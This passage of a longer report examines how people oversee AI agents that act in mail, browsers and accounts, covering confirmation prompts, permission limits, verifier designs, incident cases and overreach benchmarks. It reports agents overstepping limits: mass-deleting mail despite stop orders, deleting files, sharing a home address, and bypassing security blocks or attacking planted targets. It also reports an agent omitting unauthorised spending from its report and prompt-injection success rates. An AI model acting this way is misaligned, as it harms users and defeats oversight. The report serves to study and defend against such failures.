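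| Taking over | The user signs in to the mail account | The agent can use the whole account afterwards |
| Watching live | The user follows the screen while the agent works | A wrong click takes effect before the user can react |
| Fixed limits | The program refuses any recipient who isn't a customer | The other Anna Berg is a customer too |
| Undoing afterwards | The user calls the message back within a few seconds | The user notices the error too late |

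Agreeing on a plan with the user can settle an ambiguous request early, and clearer instructions made agents more consistent across repeated runs. Some systems also let the user change the plan while the agent works. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Plover. The paper's first author stepped in on 26 failed runs and improved 23 of them. Plover's developers present this result as an upper limit, not as what a typical user would achieve.

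Having the user take over suits passwords, which the model never needs to see. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, didn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stopped if a site required either. In the current version, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user signs in through a secure form. The credentials go to the remote browser without passing through the model, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, and a second model checks the login page for signs of phishing. Notebookcheck adds that the user can inspect the page's address and a preview of the form before typing. These measures protect the password but don't limit what the agent does once the user has signed in.

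OpenAI has also required users to watch the agent on some sites. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" that came on when the agent was logged into an e-mail or bank account, and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser similarly pauses on financial institutions' sites to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. In the cloud browser, by contrast, tasks continue after the user closes the computer, so a user who isn't watching depends entirely on the agent to pause at the right moment.

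Fixed limits don't require the user's attention during the task. The Atlas agent can't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and a logged-out mode keeps it out of the user's accounts. On the desktop, OpenAI's Codex agent needs permission for each application it uses. The user can choose "Always allow", which OpenAI recommends only for trusted applications. This avoids many prompts, but permission to use a mail program covers both reading messages and sending them.

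### How often Operator asked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an agent that the company released as a research preview in January 2025, includes a count of mistakes. OpenAI ran the agent without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing e-mail. It found 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

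- an e-mail to the wrong recipient;
- two cases in which the agent removed labels from many e-mails at once;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- a wrong item in a food order.

With only 100 prompts, the true rate of such serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. Buying shoes is a task, for example, and completing the checkout is the risky action within it. The company judged some tasks, including bank transactions and stock trades, too risky even with the user's confirmation, and trained its agent to refuse them. In a synthetic test, the agent refused 94% of these tasks. For the rest, it had to ask before doing anything that changed something outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase or sending an e-mail.

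On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI calls this figure confirmation recall, and also estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are compatible only if users catch nearly everything. If the agent asks before a share *r* of the risky actions and the user catches a share *c* of the errors shown, the risk falls by

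*r* × *c*.

If *r* is 92%, users must catch 98% of the errors to achieve a 90% reduction. Catching half of them gives a 46% reduction, and catching 10% gives a 9% reduction.

The five serious errors show how much a user's ability to catch a mistake depends on the details in the prompt. The user could have stopped the misdirected e-mail if the prompt had included the full address. But anyone who wanted a reminder would say yes to "Shall I set the medication reminder?" unless the prompt gave the date and they compared it with the prescription.

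### Rates for later models

OpenAI repeated the measurement for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and reported separate results for critical actions. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has similar scores for several models.

| Kind of action | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | not given | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes messages | not given | 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
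| Risky actions in general | 92% | 91% | 94% | 93% |

The tests may have changed between the reports, so small differences mean little. Still, the general rate has hardly changed in a year and a half, while agents have become far better at the tasks themselves. Some of the remaining failures may be errors in the test. OpenAI considered ChatGPT agent's 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were evaluation mistakes.

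A score of 98% for payments means that the agent would make 20 payments in 1,000 without asking. If 2% of its payments are wrong, and errors are equally common whether or not it asks, one payment in 2,500 would be both wrong and made without asking. The second assumption is optimistic, because an agent that mistakes "Pay now" for "Review details" would click it without asking.

Recall also leaves out unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would soon stop reading.

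OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop for approval. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests as deliberately adversarial, set in realistic mail, browser, sales and project software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The table shows how often the models caused an unintended outcome.

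| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
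| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate but lowered GPT-6 Astra's by only about an eighth. Most of Astra's improvement therefore comes from the model itself, and most of its remaining failures persist even with the policy in place. The policy helped most with transactions and least with data leaks, probably because a payment is easy to recognise, whereas an agent that pastes a customer's details into a shared document may not classify this as sending data.

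These results concern agents that act without permission. If the user approves a payment to the wrong person, it presumably doesn't count as an unauthorised transaction, so the table can't show how well confirmations catch mistakes like this. The rates come from tasks built to provoke errors, so they overstate the rates in everyday use.

### Who decides when to ask

In most of these systems, the model decides whether its next action needs approval. Simon Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had obtained Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gave the model. A published copy, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, required confirmation before "the final step of any task with external side effects". This covered purchases, deletions, appointments, messages, edits to data and moved files. The model was not to ask before intermediate steps, such as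 adding an item to a shopping cart.

That rule keeps the number of prompts down, but asking just before the last click is sometimes too late, because an agent can already have done harm by typing sensitive information into a form. OpenAI's current guide for developers also requires approval for transmitting data, and it counts this kind of typing as transmission.

Later models have followed two sets of rules. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to apply the company's own policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that the developer can adjust. For example, an accounting firm could add "ask before changing a supplier's bank details" to the second. Both policies are still text that the model has to interpret and obey, and agents in real use have sometimes ignored such rules.

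Other checks lie outside the model that acts:

| Check | What it covers | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation policy | Risky actions listed in the instructions | The acting model |
| Watch mode | Work on sensitive sites while the user is away | The product, by a fixed rule |
| Application permission | Use of a program on the computer | The user, once or for good |
| Auto-review in Codex | Certain commands outside a restricted area | A second model |
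| The developer's own code | Any action the developer chooses | A fixed rule, or the user |

Auto-review uses a second model to block commands it classifies as unsafe, without asking the user, and to instruct the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI reports that on an internal computer-use test, Auto-review cut the rate of bad outcomes from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 18.3% without such protections.

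A block also has to hold when the agent tries to get around it to finish its task. OpenAI reports that in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to bypass Auto-review's refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A rule written in ordinary code is the most predictable check. In an OpenAI example, an agent creates a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The surrounding program lets the agent type "Mira" into the name field and click the "Create badge" button, and it rejects any other action, regardless of the model's reasoning. It then reads the page and reports success only if the text is exactly "Badge ready: Mira".

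Such a rule suits a task whose correct values are known in advance. For the invoice, the program could take Anna Berg's address from the customer record and refuse to send to any other. It couldn't do this for "send the invoice to whoever asked for it last week", because a model has to work out the recipient. It is sensible to let the model ask whenever it is unsure, and to have code hold every payment, message and deletion until the user confirms, however sure the model is. OpenAI also advises developers to apply these controls in the application as well as in the model's instructions, and to limit the number of steps, the time or the cost of a run.

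### What the user should see

Suppose the agent writes, "I have prepared the March invoice for Anna Berg. Shall I send it?" This is a correct account of the instruction, so the user says yes. The draft, however, contains something else:

| | Agent's summary | Read from the draft and the PDF | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anna Berg | Anna Berg at Northside Dental | Anna Berg at Harbour Design |
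| Invoice | March | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Amount | not mentioned | $480 | $520 |

The summary fits both the right draft and the wrong one, so the user approves the intended action and the agent uses that approval to take a different one. The summary shows that the agent understood the request, which the user already assumed, but gives no evidence about the message it is about to send.

A useful confirmation prompt takes its facts from the application. If the agent is about to email an invoice, the surrounding program can read the full address from the recipient field through the accessibility tree or a script, and the invoice number, date and amount from the attached file. The prompt should also show the address from the customer record beside the one in the draft, since few people know their customers' addresses by heart. For a payment, it should show the payee's account number, the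 amount and currency, and the account the money comes from. For a deletion, it should show the number of items and whether the user can recover them.

In one of the sample prompts in OpenAI's Operator report, the agent had selected all the e-mails under a label for GitHub notifications and asked whether it should delete them, without stating how many there were. A user who expected forty would approve, even if the label covered four thousand messages or the agent had selected only the first page. The user could also look at the screen, but nothing in the question would prompt them to check the number.

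Accurate facts can still go out of date before the agent acts. A user who approves the draft from a phone an hour later is judging the screen as it was when the agent asked. OpenAI handles this in a sample program that opens a parcel's details. The program first checks that the requested click falls inside the right control. Just before clicking, it finds the control on the live page and checks again, because the page may have changed after the approval. If the click no longer falls inside the control, the program stops with an error.

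The same method would work for the invoice:

1. The program reads the recipient, the attachment and the amount from the draft and shows them to the user.
2. The user approves these exact values.
3. The program reads them again and compares them with the approved ones. Any difference cancels the approval.
4. The program presses Send through the control itself, so that the click can't land on another button.
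5. It looks for the message in the Sent folder before it reports success.

The third step guards against the harmful changes that Jiang and colleagues define. A gap remains between the last reading and the click, but it lasts milliseconds instead of an hour.

Deceptive content on a page can also make the summary wrong. A forged e-mail might claim that Anna Berg has a new address, and the agent would then mistakenly describe the attacker's address as hers. Reading the address from the draft helps only if the user can compare it with a record that the sender of the e-mail can't change. Models have become harder to mislead, but they can still be fooled. On a set of 1,810 planted instructions, OpenAI estimates that attackers with 15 attempts succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

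### Approving a state instead of steps

Even a good confirmation prompt covers only the action in question, so it wouldn't show that the agent had discarded a half-written message to another customer along the way. Yang and colleagues address this by having the user approve a result. In their example, a briefing has to move by one day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team must change, but a flight the user has already booked must not. A list of steps can't include the requirement that the flight stay unchanged.

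Their prototype, TaskVM, represents a task as three sets of facts:

- the desired state, with the values the agent should establish;
- the preserved state, with the facts it must leave alone;
- the observed state, with what the applications currently show.

The user sees all three next to the live application and can edit the first two. A task is complete only when

(*S*<sub>observed</sub> ⊨ *S*<sub>desired</sub>) and (*S*<sub>observed</sub> ⊨ *S*<sub>preserved</sub>),

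where ⊨ means "satisfies". For the invoice, the desired state would be one message to the right Anna Berg with the right PDF, and the preserved state would include every other draft. An agent that sent the invoice and lost a draft would have failed.

The agent can't declare the task complete by itself. A separate verifier takes new screenshots and compares them with the desired and preserved states. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent gets no credit for something that was already true. The verifier doesn't share the agent's reasoning, but in the tests both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two can make the same mistakes. TaskVM also uses only text that a person could see on the screen. If the mail program shows only the name "Anna Berg", neither the user nor the verifier can tell which address belongs to that name.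 The preserved state also covers only the items someone included in it.

TaskVM divides actions into three kinds by how far it can undo them. It can fully reverse some, such as ticking a box in an unsubmitted form. It can make up for others with a second action, such as sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice. The rest, such as a completed payment, are irreversible. When the user asks to go back to an earlier point, a window lists the steps TaskVM would restore and marks those it can't. The user can also pause the agent and change the goal. TaskVM then discards any action the model was still preparing for the old goal, but it can't recall one already sent.

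Yang and colleagues tested the system on 36 tasks across several applications, using the same model in every experimental condition. A run passed only if it met every applicable requirement, including those on protected data.

| System | Passed | Average share of requirements met | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87.0% | 9.2 minutes |
| Agent acting directly | 18 of 36 | 76.1% | 4.2 minutes |
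| Agent with a written plan | 17 of 36 | 73.7% | 3.1 minutes |

TaskVM's lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could be chance, and the researchers derived the tasks from TaskVM's design, which probably favours it. The other two agents' errors are still informative. The direct agent often stopped before a website had saved its changes, and the planning agent changed neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan. TaskVM also restored the earlier state in four of the six runs that required it. The other agents never did, because they had no command for it.

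### What users notice

The same researchers ran a study with 37 people, mostly students and researchers, with an average age of about 25. Each person supervised an agent on three tasks through TaskVM and three through a chat window beside a live view of the screen. The agent's behaviour came from recordings, so it was the same in both. Partway through, something unexpected happened, such as a conflicting edit by a simulated colleague, and the participant had to correct some fields without disturbing others. In some tasks, participants also rated their confidence and then answered three questions about what the agent had changed, what its current goal was and which rules applied.

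| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Sense of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Average confidence before the questions | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| All three answers correct | 57.1% | 45.0% |
| Task correct after the user's intervention | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Returns to an earlier state | 17, by 11 people | 4, by 2 people |

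With the chat window, people gave three correct answers only 9 times out of 20, although their average confidence was 71%. This is the study's most direct evidence that supervisors misjudge what an agent has done, and it agrees with the earlier experiment on people supervising a coding agent.

It is uncertain whether TaskVM helps with this. The gains in trust and sense of control were statistically significant, but only eight people answered the questions under both interfaces, too few to establish a difference in accuracy. Higher trust is good only if the agent deserves it or the user still catches its errors, and the same share of tasks ended correctly with both interfaces.

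That last result is odd because, by the end, no one had succeeded with both interfaces. Eighteen people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, and one with neither. If success with one interface were independent of success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened. The way the study assigned or scored the tasks seems a more likely cause. If so, the equal success rates are weak evidence about either interface.

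The study didn't measure approval by habit, in which a user clicks "Approve" without reading because the earlier requests were all fine. This is a danger because wrong requests are rare. With one prompt per task and Operator's rate of five serious errors in 100 tasks, a user sees 19 correct requests for every wrong one. If a newer agent makes one such error in 1,000 tasks, the user sees 999. Yang and colleagues cite research on automation in which people grew worse at passive monitoring and relied too much on systems that were very good but imperfect. Users may therefore pay less attention as agents improve, and the rule for when asking is worthwhile counts only the errors that users catch.

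Users may catch more errors when an agent asks them to confirm fewer actions. Suppose an agent could ask about 50 actions in a day, one of them wrong. If it asks about all 50, the user might catch the error 10% of the time. If it asks about only the five riskiest, the wrong one might be among them 70% of the time, and the user might then catch it 80% of the time. The chance of stopping the error would rise from 10% to 56%. These figures are invented, and the real ones would differ from person to person, but the calculation shows that a developer needs to know how attention falls as prompts accumulate, which confirmation recall doesn't measure.

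The form of the question matters too. A user can answer "Send the invoice to Anna Berg?" by reflex. If the agent instead shows both customers called Anna Berg, with their companies and addresses and neither selected, the user has to read before choosing.

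## Incidents in real use and tests of overreach

A request for confirmation protects the user only if the agent waits for the answer. In February 2026, an agent deleted e-mails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although it had been told to wait for confirmation.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue ran on a Mac mini and instructed through a chat app. Willison reproduces her posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the conversation. Together they give this sequence:

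1. Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well.
2. She told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."
3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for new text. By Yue's account, her instruction was lost in the process.
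4. The agent began running commands to move old mail to the trash in bulk. A note in one of them called this the "nuclear option".
5. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it went on running commands.
6. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 e-mails were lost and that the agent's work on the test inbox had gone well for weeks. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule about waiting for her approval. The blog SmarterArticles (2026), in *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, quotes the agent's reply: "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset."

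OpenClaw's mistake was deciding to run the mail commands at all. It used a command-line tool, so missed buttons and moving pop-ups could not have caused the failure.

### Restating a rule and following it

The agent's apparent admission that it knew the rule and broke it doesn't show that it had the rule available while it was deleting, because Yue's question had just mentioned the rule and the model could have repeated it from there. If compaction had removed the instruction, "I remember" was a false account of what happened; otherwise, the agent made the deletions despite having the instruction. Either way, the reply is poor evidence that the agent would obey the rule next time.

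Compaction doesn't explain why the agent continued the deletions despite Yue's orders to stop. The model may not have received the orders in time, because some programs hold new messages until the current series of actions ends. It may also have received them and carried on. A stop control that ends the program directly avoids this uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on the model reading and obeying a message.

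The agent's weeks of good work on the test inbox were evidence of its reliability only on small inboxes. An error rate that a user measures under easy conditions can be far too low to use as *e* in the rule for asking.

Agents that work through the screen could fail in the same way, since screenshots also fill up a model's context. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. This would help it find a lost instruction, but it would still have to look for the instruction and obey it. Restricting the agent's access is more dependable. If OpenClaw had been allowed to read mail but not delete it, it could still have made every suggestion Yue wanted, and losing her instruction would have done no harm.

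### Other reported incidents

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026). It is unclear whether Claude worked through commands, a file tool or the screen. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, but Claude had done nothing to ensure that a copy existed.

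Deletions like these have more to do with permissions and recovery than with clicking. A single command can remove every file that matches a pattern, including files the user had forgotten. SmarterArticles describes a related test, led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which the command-line agent Claude Code received a cleanup job and deleted the only copy of a production credentials file. A backup or a restriction to one folder might have prevented the loss.

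An agent's messages can cause harm that restoring a backup cannot undo. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without his knowledge. Muse runs on a cloud computer, but it is unclear whether it operated Marketplace by clicking or through a direct connection.

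Robb had wanted the agent to bargain, so sending some messages was part of its job. But sharing his address with a stranger could not be undone. The last message was also false, and the agent, running on a remote computer, had no way of knowing whether Robb was at home. If it had paused before sharing the address, he could have refused or chosen another meeting place.

Users can also find out late what an agent did because its report is incomplete. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. It is again unclear what interface the agent used. A supervisor who read only the report would have missed the spending, but the wallet's transaction record would have shown it.

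The closest reports to an incident in a graphical interface concern banks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that unvetted AI agents were accessing accounts at American banks, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among those trying to contain the risks. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions.

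An agent with a customer's password probably uses the same web pages as the customer, though it could also send requests to the bank's servers without displaying a page. The bank can record what the agent does in the account, but it normally doesn't have the customer's instructions, so it can't easily tell whether the agent overreached or the customer asked for something unusual.

Well-documented cases of an agent clicking the wrong control in a user's real account are hard to find. The errors OpenAI found in Operator, such as the e-mail to the wrong recipient, came from its own trial. The scarcity of public cases doesn't show that such errors are rare, because a wrong click may leave only a changed setting, which users may assume they changed themselves. Commands, by contrast, leave a readable log, which is how Yue could show what her agent had done.

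### Why case reports give no error rate

These cases prove that the failures are possible. They don't show how often the failures occur, because nobody counts the times an agent sorted an inbox correctly. If people give agents *N* tasks, a share *f* of them fail in a certain way and a share *r* of those failures become public, the expected number of reports is

*N* × *f* × *r*.

Public reports alone can't show how often agents fail, because the number of tasks attempted and the share of failures that become public are both unknown. If there are ten reports and one failure in 1,000 becomes public, there were about 10,000 failures. The failure rate would be 1% over a million tasks, but 0.01% over 100 million. For the same reason, a rise in reports could come from more use, more press interest or worse agents.

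Some incidents are also more likely than others to become public. Fortune (2026) described Yue as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and a safety specialist losing control of an agent is more newsworthy than an accountant doing so. Failures that nobody notices never become public.

Incident registers repeat these gaps and can add others. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary in which the agent "ignored her commands". The summary omits compaction, which Yue considered the cause and which matters most to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

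Case reports are still useful for deciding what to test. One clear case can refute a claim that an agent can't do something, and researchers can recreate the situation and run it many times.

### Exceeding authority in 19.2% of runs

Zhang, Li and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, 2026). Of these tasks, 44 follow the original cases, and the other 242 vary the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent.

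Each task has a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the agent has to diagnose a programming error and may consult a forum. It may not post there from the user's account. An agent that posts the user's code and then reports the right fix has completed the task and exceeded its authority. The main measure is

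out-of-authorisation rate = runs with at least one listed action / all runs.

The agents worked with simulated services and files through software tools, not through a screen. Nothing technically blocked the forbidden action, and every task could be completed by permitted means. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal to do something on the list. Each run was limited to 35 turns and about five minutes.

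The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (OpenHands and the agent kits of OpenAI and Anthropic), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's kit.

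Runs that completed the task included a forbidden action about as often as runs that did not. The share was 19.1% among the 6,327 completed runs. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

More reasoning didn't help overall either. The overreach rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The surrounding software mattered for some models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's software and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

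Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. In one version, a third party had planted a malicious instruction or a forged approval. In the other, the pressure was ordinary, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction in the agent's memory or a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Another ordinary pressure was having so much material that the agent lost an early detail about its limits, as happened with Yue's inbox.

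| Model | Ordinary pressure | Malicious instruction or forgery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Every model overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than when given planted instructions, although the difference for GLM 5.3 could be due to chance. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the gap. A defence that only detects attacks would miss the more common kind of overreach in these tests.

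In another 91 pairs, the forbidden action either did direct harm, such as exposing private data or losing money, or did none. Agents took it 17.9% of the time when it did harm and 20.8% of the time when it did not, a difference that could be chance. They showed little extra restraint when more was at stake, although the rule for asking requires it.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and kind of task, asking was associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping. Asking may not be the cause, because agents may ask more often on tasks where they would have been careful anyway. Even if asking explained the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%. The simulated user never approved a forbidden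 action, so agents that asked and still overstepped must have acted before asking, asked about something else or disregarded the answer. A real user who approves requests by habit would stop fewer violations.

The paper overstates its main result when it says that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The researchers built every task around a kind of pressure known to lead agents astray, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious material. Everyday tasks are mostly easier, so the everyday rate is probably lower. However, the measure counts only the actions on each task's list and misses any other overreach. The original cases also came from public English-language sources, so they reflect which failures people chose to share.

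The grading was fairly reliable. A person who labelled 100 runs agreed with the model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on all 100 verdicts about completion and 97 about authorisation. In one disputed run, an agent told to send a performer's show dates to a booking agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person considered this outside the instruction, but the judge didn't. Users would probably disagree too, so an agent can settle some of these boundaries only by asking the user.

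Since the agents never had to find a button, none of the 19.2% is due to grounding errors. An agent using a graphical interface could overstep for the same reasons and could also misclick.

### OpenAI's test with planted targets

AuthorizationBench did not include GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the model for a different kind of overreach and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

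OpenAI's test uses ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a given program and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and put a second flag in the systems that ran the test. Breaking into those systems was easier than solving the exercise, but it wasn't part of the assignment. OpenAI built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central.

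The OpenAI system card gives a rate of 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never took the shortcut of attacking the planted targets, even though it solved the assigned exercise in only 1.3% of cases. OpenAI hadn't trained the model on such targets, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

The improvement is large, but a 0% result doesn't mean the true rate is zero. A success rate of 1.3% requires at least 75 runs. If there were only 75, the 0% result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. More runs would lower that limit, but only for this kind of exercise. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. It also advises reading such results alongside its findings on models that recognise when they are being tested.

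Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to ordinary work. It begins just after the agent has met a barrier in a workplace application, such as a message denying access, which it should respect. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%, despite its perfect record on the planted targets. The stakes were mostly low, and the test left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

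OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, which reflects normal use better than exercises designed to provoke failure. On matched tasks, the model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes such behaviour as very rare overall. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than its task required.
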